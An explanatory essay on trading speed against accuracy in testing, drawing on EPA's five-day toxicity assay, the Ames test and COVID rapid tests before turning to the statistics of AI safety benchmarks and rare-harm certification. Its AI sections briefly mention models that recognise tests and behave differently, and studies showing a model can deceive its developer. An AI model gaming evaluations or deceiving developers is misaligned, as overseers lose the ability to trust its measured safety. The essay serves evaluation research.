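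As early as 1986, Omenn and Lave wrote in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity* that most of the chemicals people encounter had not been properly tested for whether they cause cancer, and that the latest laboratory tests on cells were accurate enough to screen them. Two years later, an analysis in *Nature* compared the standard slow test, which exposes rodents to a chemical for most of their lives, with no test at all. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) call this analysis a classic in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. It used a two-by-two table of whether a chemical causes cancer in people and whether it causes cancer in rodents, and found that the slow test was not cost-effective for most chemicals. Because this finding covers only the slow test, it could support leaving most chemicals untested just as well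 as using faster tests.

### The price of waiting

One simple way to compare a fast test with a slow one is to calculate what each costs per correct decision. Price, Hubbell and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, divide the cost of a test by the number of years in which regulators have its result and decide correctly, counting later years for less. In their example, a test costs $5 million, takes ten years and leads to the right decision 90% of the time. Over a 20-year period, with a discount rate of 3%, it costs $0.85 million per year of correct decisions. By the same formula, shortening the test to two years would lower this to $0.42 million, while making the ten-year test always right would lower it only to $0.76 million.

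Price and colleagues compared five hypothetical tests and found that a fivefold cut in cost or duration could matter more than a fivefold cut in uncertainty. Uncertainty mattered about as much as cost and duration when the decision depended on small differences in risk. But their measure is crude, and it treats all mistakes as equally bad. By this measure, no test could beat a coin toss, which is free and answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. Price and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that regulators can't decide anything without a test.

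The framework of Hagiwara and colleagues does count the consequences of mistakes. People differ both in the dose that would make them ill and in the dose they receive. If both doses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the share of the population that becomes ill is

*R* = Φ((μₑ − μₜ)/√(σₑ² + σₜ²)),

where μₑ is the typical dose people receive, μₜ is the typical dose that causes illness, σₑ and σₜ are the spreads around them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. For an untested chemical, regulators don't know μₜ. EPA's starting estimate covers about six orders of magnitude, so the chemical could be a million times more toxic at one end of the range than at the other. A test narrows this range, and regulators then decide whether to reduce exposure.

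Hagiwara and colleagues consider two kinds of regulator. One chooses the reduction in exposure with the lowest expected total cost of illness and controls. The other acts only when the risk is almost certainly above a set limit, and asks for more data if the limit falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimated risk. For both, the net value of a test is its value of information minus the costs of delay and testing.

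### Five days or two years

EPA applied this framework to a new method it had developed for chemicals with no toxicity data. Researchers give rats a chemical for five days, measure gene activity in twelve tissues, and find the dose at which the most sensitive group of genes responds. From this they calculate a daily dose that is unlikely to harm people over the long term. They don't learn what kind of harm a higher dose would do. In the traditional study, researchers dose at least 100 rodents per group for up to two years and examine their organs for disease.

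EPA had reason to think the two methods would usually agree. In 32 studies of more than 140 chemicals, the doses that changed gene activity were close to the doses that caused visible harm in longer studies. The typical error was about as large as the disagreement between two long animal studies.

The table gives figures from Hagiwara's *Case Study Results* for a chemical with medium exposure and a regulator who weighs costs and benefits. Perfect, immediate knowledge of the chemical's toxicity would be worth $154 billion.

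| | Five-day study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the assessment is finished | 6 months | 8 years |
| Cost of the test | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Value of the result if it came immediately | $133 billion | $143 billion |
| Loss from waiting | $12 billion | $169 billion |
| Net value over 20 years | $121 billion | −$26 billion |

The extra information from the two-year study is worth only $10 billion, far less than the cost of waiting for it. The whole process takes eight years, half of which go to the review and paperwork after the animal test. The cost of the test itself is too small to affect the comparison.

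In the 2023 draft, EPA ran 306 scenarios with different exposures, illnesses, control costs and population sizes. For the regulator who weighs costs and benefits, 81% favored the five-day method, 19% favored neither and none favored the two-year study. For the regulator with a target, 9% needed no test, and 89% to 99% of the rest favored the five-day method, depending on the measure of value. The median advantage of the five-day method was about $47 billion for the first regulator and $81 billion for the second.

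In the baseline scenario with the highest and most variable exposure, "neither" means that both tests had negative value, not that they tied. The chemical was probably so dangerous already that even a six-month wait did more harm than the result was worth, so the regulator should have reduced exposure immediately, without a test.

The net value of −$26 billion is odd, since a free result can't hurt someone who interprets it correctly. The loss comes from assuming that the regulator does nothing while waiting. In this scenario, the best action on existing knowledge is to cut exposure by 78% immediately. Suppose the regulator did this and adjusted the cut when a result arrived, and that each result is worth the same amount in every year after it arrives. Ignoring discounting, the five-day study would be worth about 133 × 19.5/20 = $130 billion and the two-year study about 143 × 12/20 = $86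 billion. The five-day study is still worth more, and would be even if its result, without any delay, were worth only 62% as much as the two-year study's.

But by the same arithmetic, running both tests is better. The regulator would use the five-day result for seven and a half years and the two-year result for the remaining twelve, for a total of about $136 billion. The slow test adds around $6 billion of that and costs $4 million. EPA compared the two methods only as alternatives, so its percentages don't show that the slow test is a waste of money once a fast result exists.

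### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In the sensitivity analyses, the fast method's advantage depends on the costs of illness and of controls. The baseline assumes an illness that costs $10,000 per person per year. At $1,000, waiting does less harm, so the two-year study has positive value too. At $110,000, EPA's figure for a fatal outcome, neither test is worth the wait. EPA also used European data to lower the maximum yearly cost of controls from $23.1 billion to $578 million, which had a similar effect to raising the cost of illness. In these analyses, immediate precautions are better than waiting for either test when controls are cheap or the illness is severe.

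Better exposure data sometimes made toxicity testing unnecessary for the regulator with a target. The two-year study had the higher net value for that regulator in two scenarios in this analysis and one in the baseline. The baseline exception was the chemical with the lowest and least variable exposure.

An outside panel reviewed the draft in July 2023. In its *Report of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Board of Scientific Counselors* (2024), the panel called the conclusions highly robust but questioned several inputs. EPA had assumed that regulators know nothing about a chemical's toxicity beforehand, although few chemicals have no relevant data. The panel asked EPA to better justify the eight-year duration and to add a version with six years. EPA had taken control costs from air pollution rules, although the tests concerned chemicals that people swallow. The estimate of the five-day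 method's precision came from only 12 chemical evaluations, compared with 600 for the traditional method. The panel also wanted EPA to acknowledge the value lost by not learning which organs a chemical damages.

The panel's most important comment was that the main conclusion is almost obvious if the five-day method gives reliable results. A separate panel was reviewing whether it does. The value-of-information analysis therefore shows how much speed is worth once people trust the fast test, but helps very little in deciding whether to trust it. The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors also warned against treating the results as support for abandoning the traditional assessment in other contexts.

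The final report (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024, *EPA Value of Information Report*) still concluded that a faster assessment has large health and economic benefits. EPA (2024) listed the method as a formal assessment product. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, a web page updated in July 2025, describes the method as released and says that an assessment takes less than a year once the chemical is in the laboratory.

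Simon, Ryman and Becker (2024), in *Value of information case study*, soon applied EPA's framework to an even quicker method, the "threshold of toxicological concern", a generic safe dose that regulators infer from data on other chemicals without testing the new one. They concluded that the framework strongly supports using it. Two of the three work for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, but their argument is still a fair test of the framework, which gives speed so much weight that the quickest method will often win, as long as people accept the error estimate that comes with it.

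### The Ames test

Toxicologists have been too optimistic about a fast test before. In the 1970s, the biochemist Bruce Ames and colleagues developed a test that exposes *Salmonella* bacteria to a chemical and counts the resulting mutations within days. According to the National Academies' *The Mutagenicity of Carcinogenic Compounds*, researchers first validated the test on chemicals already known to cause cancer in animals, and later used it to screen unknown ones. About 90% of the known carcinogens in the early work tested positive, and McCann and Ames argued that most carcinogens cause mutations.

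*Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) reports a harder trial, in which researchers ran the Ames *Salmonella* test and three other cell tests on 73 chemicals that had recently been through two-year rodent studies. Each test agreed with the rodent results for only about 60% of the chemicals. A companion paper, *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens* (Tennant, Spalding and colleagues, 1987), reported that the Ames test detected only about half of the carcinogens.

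Combining the four tests hardly helped, because they tended to flag the same chemicals and make the same errors. All four detect damage to genetic material, so they can all miss a chemical that causes cancer in another way.

The rodent studies are also an imperfect standard. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species does so in a second about 75% of the time, even in similar experiments, so no cell test could be expected to match the rodent results perfectly. But the fall from the early results is still a reason for caution about any fast test validated on familiar cases. EPA's reviewers raised a similar issue when they asked how the chemicals in the analysis compare with the range of chemicals EPA might test with the five-day method.

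### Why a weaker virus test could control an epidemic better

In 2020, the standard test for the COVID-19 virus was PCR, a laboratory method that could detect about 1,000 copies of the virus's genetic material per milliliter. Rapid tests needed about 100,000. In *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* (2021), Larremore, Wilder and colleagues argued that this hundredfold difference hardly matters if the purpose is to stop people from infecting others.

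Their reasoning depends on how the amount of virus changes during an infection. People seem to be infectious only above about a million copies per milliliter, which both PCR and the rapid test can detect. Early in an infection, the virus multiplies from 1,000 copies to 100,000 in about a day, so PCR could detect it only about a day sooner than the rapid test. PCR results often took 24 to 48 hours, which could cancel out that lead. Late in an infection, PCR stays positive for longer, but by then the person is barely infectious and isolating them achieves little.

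Larremore and colleagues simulated 10,000 infected people, 35% of whom would isolate because of symptoms unless a test found them earlier. Weekly testing removed 62% to 66% of their total infectiousness, depending on the test, and testing every two weeks removed 45% to 47%. In one example, a person takes a test two days after their viral load peaks. If the result is immediate, isolation prevents 65% of that person's infectiousness. If the result takes two days, isolation prevents only 31%, because 34% occurs during the wait.

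The pattern was the same in simulated epidemics in a university-like population of 20,000 and in a model of New York City with 8.4 million people. Larremore and colleagues also simulated an outbreak that had already reached 4% of the population, with each infected person infecting 1.5 others on average. They assumed that 75% of people took a rapid test every three days and that the tests missed 10% of positives because of bad swabs. Testing drove the simulated epidemic toward extinction within six weeks, with 88% fewer infections than without testing.

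*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies* (2020) gives similar results from a separate model of a college with 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. With a test that detects 70% of infections, testing every day led to 162 infections, every three days to 379, and every week to 1,840. With a test that detects 90%, daily testing led to 149 infections and weekly testing to 1,118. A college would therefore have fewer infections using the weaker test every three days than the stronger one every week. But sensitivity matters more when testing is less frequent. Switching to the stronger test reduced infections by 8% under daily testing and by 39% under weekly testing.

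Frequent testing is practical because rapid tests are cheap. *Modeling the effectiveness of RT-PCR, RT-LAMP, and antigen testing strategies* puts a PCR test at $78.19 and a rapid antigen test at $1.19, so a college could run about 65 rapid tests for the price of one PCR test. However, these prices don't account for false positives. The college model assumes that 2% of uninfected people test positive, so daily testing would wrongly flag about 100 healthy students a day.

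The models also rely on optimistic assumptions about how people behave. Johns Hopkins researchers reviewed an early version of *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 surveillance* and pointed out that its model assumed everyone took part and everyone who tested positive isolated perfectly. They also noted an exception to the title's claim. With weekly tests and same-day results, the more sensitive test led to less than half as many cases as the less sensitive one, but this advantage shrank considerably if its results were even slightly late.

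### Liverpool and the English schools

In November 2020, the British government offered rapid tests to everyone in Liverpool without symptoms. The organizers hoped that three quarters of residents would be tested every week. In the first four weeks, only a quarter were tested, most of them just once, according to *Study‐design in pandemics*. The main argument for using a less accurate test was that people would take it often, and most of the city didn't.

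The rapid test also missed more infections than expected. The University of Liverpool team had insisted that around 6,000 people take a PCR test alongside it. The rapid test detected 28 (40%) of the 70 people whose PCR test was positive. *Rapid antigen testing in COVID-19 management for school-aged children* calls this substantially lower than in the first official validation, though still potentially very useful. *Test performance of lateral flow rapid antigen tests for COVID-19*, a later study of Welsh care home staff, found a sensitivity of only about 26%.

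Supporters replied that PCR was the wrong standard, because it also detects people who are no longer infectious. Interim Liverpool figures in *Sense and sensitivity* give them some support. The rapid test detected 49% of all PCR-positive people but 86% of those with the most virus. Critics saw this argument as an excuse, and *Study‐design in pandemics* criticizes officials for changing the criteria several times to claim better sensitivity for "infectiousness". Both sides have a point. Larremore and colleagues had made infectiousness the target before the pilot began, but a test's defenders can explain away almost any poor result if they can redefine what the test is meant to detect after seeing the results.

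People with a negative rapid test had a 99.2% chance of a negative PCR test, but this figure was less helpful than it looked because only 1.5% of those tested were PCR-positive. A test that always came out negative would have scored 98.5% on the same measure.

Many observers considered the test unfit for mass screening because of its false negatives. They worried that infected people who tested negative would feel reassured and see more people. Suppose that all infected people are equally infectious and that those who test positive stop infecting others. If the test detects 40% of infections, the program reduces spread unless the other 60% increase their risky contacts by more than two thirds (0.4/0.6). At the Welsh figure of 26%, an increase of about a third would cancel the benefit. If people who test positive don't isolate properly, even smaller increases would be enough. False reassurance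 could therefore plausibly make a very weak test harmful, but at Liverpool's 40% sensitivity this would take a large change in behavior.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in 201 English schools and colleges, because it measured what happened when people acted on the results. In half of the schools, close contacts of an infected person isolated at home. In the others, contacts took a rapid test each morning and went to school if it was negative, as described in *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*. Their restrictions ended after five negative tests over seven days. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of the British evidence, reports that this and another randomized trial found daily testing non-inferior to isolation, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The reviewers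 rated the certainty as moderate because one modeling study had concluded that daily testing could not contain outbreaks. The school trial used a different brand of test from Liverpool's, and children took it every day under supervision. The trial supports frequent testing with a clear follow-up, and Liverpool provided much less than that.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

In both fields, harm continued while people waited for a result, because the chemicals in EPA's figures were already in use and the virus was already spreading. An AI model already in use is in a similar position. A model awaiting release is more like a chemical that nobody has sold yet, so the huge losses from waiting in EPA's table have no direct equivalent for it.

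Toxicologists and epidemiologists also knew roughly what they wanted to measure. A person's viral load is a good guide to whether they can infect others, and the dose that damages an animal's organs is a reasonable guide to the dose that would harm people. AI evaluators have no measures this reliable for the risks they worry about most. For example, nobody knows how a score on the Virology Capabilities Test translates into the probability that a model helps someone cause an outbreak.

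AI evaluators can easily repeat tests, often more cheaply than a college can swab its students, but repetition may not correct errors. Repeating a rapid virus test works mainly because the infection changes. Someone with too little virus to detect on Monday may have a thousand times more by Wednesday, and the same test will then detect it. An AI model stays the same until its developer updates it, so repetition helps most after an update, or when the rounds differ from one another more than the four cell tests of 1987 did.

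Some AI models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it, which the virus and the rats could not do. But the largest difference is that AI safety has no accepted reference test. Liverpool's organizers learned within weeks that their test missed 60% of infections, because thousands of people had also taken PCR tests. The 1987 researchers could measure the failings of the Ames test because laboratories had already spent years on rodent studies of the same 73 chemicals. An AI evaluation that misses 60% of dangerous models could stay in use for years without anyone noticing. Slow, rigorous AI studies therefore have a value that a calculation for a single release leaves out. Even if a study finishes too late to affect the model it tested, evaluators can run their quick tests on the same model and compare the results to learn how far to trust those tests on the next one.

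## What cheap, noisy tests can and cannot show

Even without a reference test, evaluators can work out how much they would learn from a test of a given size if it measured the right thing. The amount depends heavily on the question. A few hundred noisy trials are often enough to show which of two systems is better, but thousands may be too few to show that a system almost never does something dangerous.

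### One label on many items

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two filters better recognizes harmful requests. People label test requests as harmful or harmless, and sometimes make mistakes. With 300 labels, the developer could label 300 requests once each, or label 100 requests three times each and use the majority label. Benchmark designers commonly collect several labels per item because they want a clean answer key. However, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one noisy label on each of many items is usually better than several labels on fewer items when the goal is to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers with a fixed number of labels.

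To see why, we can score each request +1 if only the better filter matches the label, −1 if only the worse filter does, and 0 if both do or neither does. The better filter wins if the total is positive. If labelers are right with probability *q* and the better filter is more accurate by a margin ε, the expected score per request is (2*q* − 1)ε. Label noise shrinks this score, but it stays positive as long as labelers do better than chance.

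Labeling three times as many requests is better than labeling each request three times. If each label is right with probability *q*, the majority of three is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. Using the majority multiplies the expected gap between the filters by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1.5 and is only 1.32 when labelers are right 80% of the time. Labeling three times as many requests leaves the expected gap unchanged but divides the random error by √3, which has the same effect as multiplying the gap by 1.73. For example, if the filters are right 85% and 75% of the time, labelers are right 75% of the time and all errors are independent, labeling 300 requests once each identifies the better filter with a probability of about 93%, compared with about 87% for labeling 100 requests three times each.

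The comparison of 1.5 with 1.73 is only a heuristic, because it compares upper bounds on the probability of error. Dorner and Hardt's full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the rate at which an unlikely average becomes less likely as the sample grows. The proof covers any odd number of labels per item, but only for sufficiently large budgets. They conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets. In a numerical search through nearly five billion combinations of settings, one label per item was best in all of them.

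The theorem's most important exception is when label errors favor the worse classifier, which can happen if its developer trained it on part of the test set. Suppose labelers are right 60% of the time on requests that only the better filter gets right, and 90% of the time on requests that only the worse one gets right. The expected gap in the example is then negative, so collecting more requests would make the developer more confident in the worse filter. The developer would need at least 13 labels per request before the better filter could be expected to score higher. Several labels per item can also be worthwhile if new items are expensive, or if the developer wants to know a filter's exact accuracy. Dorner and Hardt haven't extended the proof to tasks with more than two categories.

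They still recommend starting with several labels for each item in a small sample, to check whether labelers understand the task and whether their mistakes are random. This is cheap, and it catches systematic errors, which a larger test set wouldn't fix.

### Rankings and scores

Rankings also tend to hold when a new test lowers every model's score. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built by the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their order hardly changed.

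*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested a much bigger change. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset the same size as ImageNet from unrelated categories, using web images that nobody had checked. They then trained six well-known model designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The best design was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. However, each design had been chosen because it marked a notable advance, so the six were probably easier to rank than six competing models from the same month would be.

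Shortened benchmarks show a similar pattern, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains part of it. A random selection of items may be easier or harder than the whole benchmark. Because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, an easy selection raises nearly all their scores. This shared shift makes the scores wrong but largely cancels out when someone compares two models. The typical size of the shift is proportional to √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*), where *M* is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between them. Testing more models shrinks only the second term, so it cannot eliminate the shift.

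Across 70 benchmarks, Ling and colleagues found that scores on a random tenth of the items were within about 3 points of the full result on average for text, and within 5.5 points for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. With 2% of the items, the average errors were about 7 and 13 points. A few selections had much larger errors. To avoid these, evaluators can draw many random selections and keep the one on which a few cheap models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool.

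The closer two models' scores are, the more items a test needs to rank them correctly. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures the smallest difference between two models that a shortened benchmark ranks correctly at least 80% of the time. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, that difference was 16 points with 10 items, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000, using one popular method of choosing items. With about 250 items or more, random selection did as well as more sophisticated methods on most of the benchmarks, and it could separate models 2 points apart. But among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs differed by no more than 5 points, which is too little for a 25-item test to rank them reliably.

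The same problem affects the top of the rankings even on full benchmarks. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the scores of neighboring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, since a task that every agent or no agent solves can't separate one agent from another. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In the hardest check, on agents built with unfamiliar software, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, although predictions of exact scores became much worse. The drawback for safety is that the rule removes the tasks almost no agent can do yet, which are where a new dangerous capability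 would first appear. Ndzomga recommends full runs at major jumps in capability, but evaluators may not know that a jump has happened until they run the hard tasks.

Adding tasks to a benchmark can also be a poor use of money. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how much model rankings depend on the tasks and on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise a ranking's reliability, measured from 0 to 1, by at most about 0.10, because the same scaffold would favor some models on every task. On a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

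Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks helped much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. These are projections from a statistical model, but like the earlier example of two independent quick tests, they support running several short, different tests instead of one long one.

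### Errors that more items cannot fix

All of these savings concern random error. As with the bathroom scale, the expected squared error of a test score is variance/*n* + bias². The two terms add because the random part of the error averages zero, so its product with the bias also averages zero. For a yes-or-no item with probability *p* of a yes, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25.

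A test that overstates a model's rate of dishonest answers by 15 percentage points has a bias of 0.15. With 100 items, and assuming maximum variance, its mean squared error is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. An unbiased test with only 25 items has an error of 0.010. Adding items to the biased test never brings its error below 0.0225, and an unbiased test needs only 12 items to do better than that. Doubling the biased test to 200 items lowers its error to 0.02375, whereas reducing the bias to 0.10 at 100 items lowers it to 0.0125. An evaluator who suspects a bias of this size should therefore spend any additional money first on finding its cause.

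A biased test can still rank models correctly if the bias is the same for every model. A test that overstates every model's dishonesty by 15 points still ranks the most honest model first. The ranking can be wrong when the bias differs between models, which happens easily with language models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that evaluators don't know what a model saw in training, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agreed much better after the researchers gave all the models similar preparation.

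Cheap evaluations often use a language model to grade the answers, which adds another bias. Evaluators can estimate this bias by having people grade a small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers software for this and methods for evaluations of fewer than 100 items, for which there was almost no guidance. But Hardt writes that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

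Safety rankings carry over from one benchmark to another much less well than the ImageNet results might suggest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares how four benchmarks rank twelve models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.10, which is no better than chance. The benchmarks test different behaviors, such as carrying out harmful tasks and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, so they could all be valid. But a model's being safest on one benchmark gives little reason to expect it to be safest on another.

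Benchmarks meant to test the same thing often give different results too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by concept. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often produced model rankings that were only weakly correlated. The designers may have understood the concept differently, or some of the benchmarks may measure something else.

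Rough safety tests seem able to identify the safest and least safe models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports rankings of 13 models under several scoring conditions. The top and bottom models mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved around, one by nine places. A developer could use such a test to rule out an unusually unsafe model, but shouldn't use it to choose between two average ones.

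### What a clean result says about rare harms

Suppose a model produces harmful output with probability *p* on each trial, and *n* independent trials produce none. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If there are no failures in 30 trials, failure rates up to about 10% remain plausible. With no failures in 3,000 trials, that limit falls to about 0.1%. At a million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand harmful responses daily.

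Kaur uses this reasoning to work out which claims a clean result can support. The table compares two possibilities after a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. One is that the model has the stated harm rate, and the other is that it has half that rate. The last two columns show how the result changes the odds in favor of the higher rate. A multiplier near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way.

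| Higher harm rate | Chance of no failures at this rate | Odds multiplier after no failures | Odds multiplier after exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

When the choice is between a failure rate of 1 in 100 and half that rate, a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. Even a single failure favors the lower rate, because it is fewer than expected at either rate. For rarer harms, a clean result quickly becomes uninformative. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always pass, and so will one that fails half as often. Kaur calculates that, for a test of this size, a clean result and a single failure are equally informative at a rate of about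 1 in 750, and below that rate the failure is more informative.

The contrast is much greater if the question is whether a model can do something at all. Suppose testers look for a way to make a model give working instructions for a weapon. If the model is capable of this, they have a 20% chance of finding a way, and if it isn't, they have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting one. A reported success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.20/0.01 = 20. Finding nothing multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, which is only a slight reduction because testers would find nothing 80% of the time even if the model were capable. Reproducing a success strengthens the evidence further by making a false alarm less likely.

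These calculations make two assumptions that favor benchmarks. The first is that the prompts are independent, but designers often write many variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and responses within a family have a correlation of just 0.1, Kaur's correction makes them equivalent to only about 153 independent prompts. The second is that the test prompts resemble the requests a model will get in use. Kaur found that two popular safety benchmarks differ considerably from a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Most real users aren't attackers, though, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send, but we would need data on real attacks to know.

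Skilled testers can partly escape these limits by making model failures more common. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. A rough but clever attack can therefore provide more evidence than a large, well-controlled benchmark. However, a hundred prompts count as only one trial if the attacker bases each one on the response to the last.

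### Why striking results from small studies shrink

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, even when every measurement is unbiased. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's rate of deception by 5 percentage points. Researchers run 200 trials on the old version and 200 on the new one, with rates near 50%, so the standard error of the difference is 5 points. They report the result only if it is statistically significant, which requires a difference of at least 9.8 points, about twice the true effect. The measured difference will be that large by luck about 17% of the time, and those results will show an average improvement of about 12.5 points.

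With 800 trials per version, the average significant result would be about 6.9 points, and with 3,200 it would be close to the true 5. The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, so it would vanish even in small studies if researchers reported every result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the same problem among the threats to trials with too few participants.

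*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent tradeoff between two safety skills that disappeared when more models were tested. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless behavior in records of other agents were worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Another correlation, between a safety score and general knowledge, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

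An easy remedy is to run the test again on fresh items or models before believing the size of an effect. The selection that inflated the first result doesn't affect the second, as long as the researchers report it whatever it shows. Researchers who run many rough tests and publicize only the most alarming or most reassuring results have no protection against this selection.

### Which questions tolerate noise

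Noise matters least in tests of whether something can happen. Several safety studies have tried to show that a model can deceive its developer. One reproducible case is enough to show this, and the sample size hardly matters. But that case is weak evidence of how often the model would do it elsewhere.

Evaluators can use a cheap, noisy test to screen for models that need a closer look if the behavior they are looking for is common. Thirty attempts will reveal misbehavior at least once 96% of the time if the model misbehaves on 10% of attempts, but only 3% of the time if it misbehaves on 0.1% of them. A false alarm leads to extra follow-up work, but a miss can be much worse, so a screen should flag doubtful cases.

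A noisy test can still rank models correctly when they are far apart and any bias is about the same for all of them. Ranking them on rare behaviors is much harder. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. A developer who cites such a benchmark to claim that a new version is "twice as safe" usually can't know whether that is true.

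Safety policies often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is determined by its score rather than its rank. Hardy and colleagues found scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined. A rough test can still show which side of the threshold a model is on if the model is far from it. If the threshold is 50% and the test is sound, a score of 10% on 38 tasks is enough to conclude that the model is below it, but a score of 45% isn't.

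Showing that a model has no important effect takes more data. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses studies of whether AI helps people do harm, where missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm. It recommends a sample large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. For an effect of half a standard deviation, this takes about 104 people per group, compared with 63 for the conventional 80%. If a study finds no significant difference, researchers should also test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

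Rough tests are least suited to certifying that a harm is rare. Kaur calculates how many clean trials a regulator would need if they started at even odds and thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 to choose between harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, and about 92,000 to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Once the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that it is the true one. For harms that might be this rare, Kaur advises evaluators to state that a clean benchmark result cannot certify safety and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

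## How young sciences choose between exploring and settling on a method

A field has to decide how long to keep trying different methods before it agrees on one, much as a single evaluator has to decide how many prompts to run. Nobody can rerun the history of a science to see what agreeing earlier or later would have done, so the evidence comes mostly from simulated research communities and from the history of measurement.

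### Exploration and exploitation

The usual terms for this choice come from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). Exploration means searching, experimenting and taking risks, and exploitation means refining and using what already works. An organization that only explores runs many experiments but benefits from few of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method. March argues that organizations tend to favor exploitation because its rewards are faster and more certain. People can also become so practiced at an inferior method that a superior one looks worse when they try it.

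March simulated an organization of 50 people trying to learn 30 yes-or-no facts. The people start with random beliefs, and the organization's official view starts out blank. In each period, people who disagree with the official view on a fact may switch to it, and the official view moves toward the majority opinion among the people who are currently more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false.

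The official view became most accurate when people were slow to adopt it and the organization was quick to learn from them. Slow learners kept their own opinions long enough for the organization to pick up the good ones. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mixture's average speed. But fast learners got most of the benefit from improvements that came mainly from slow learners, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly.

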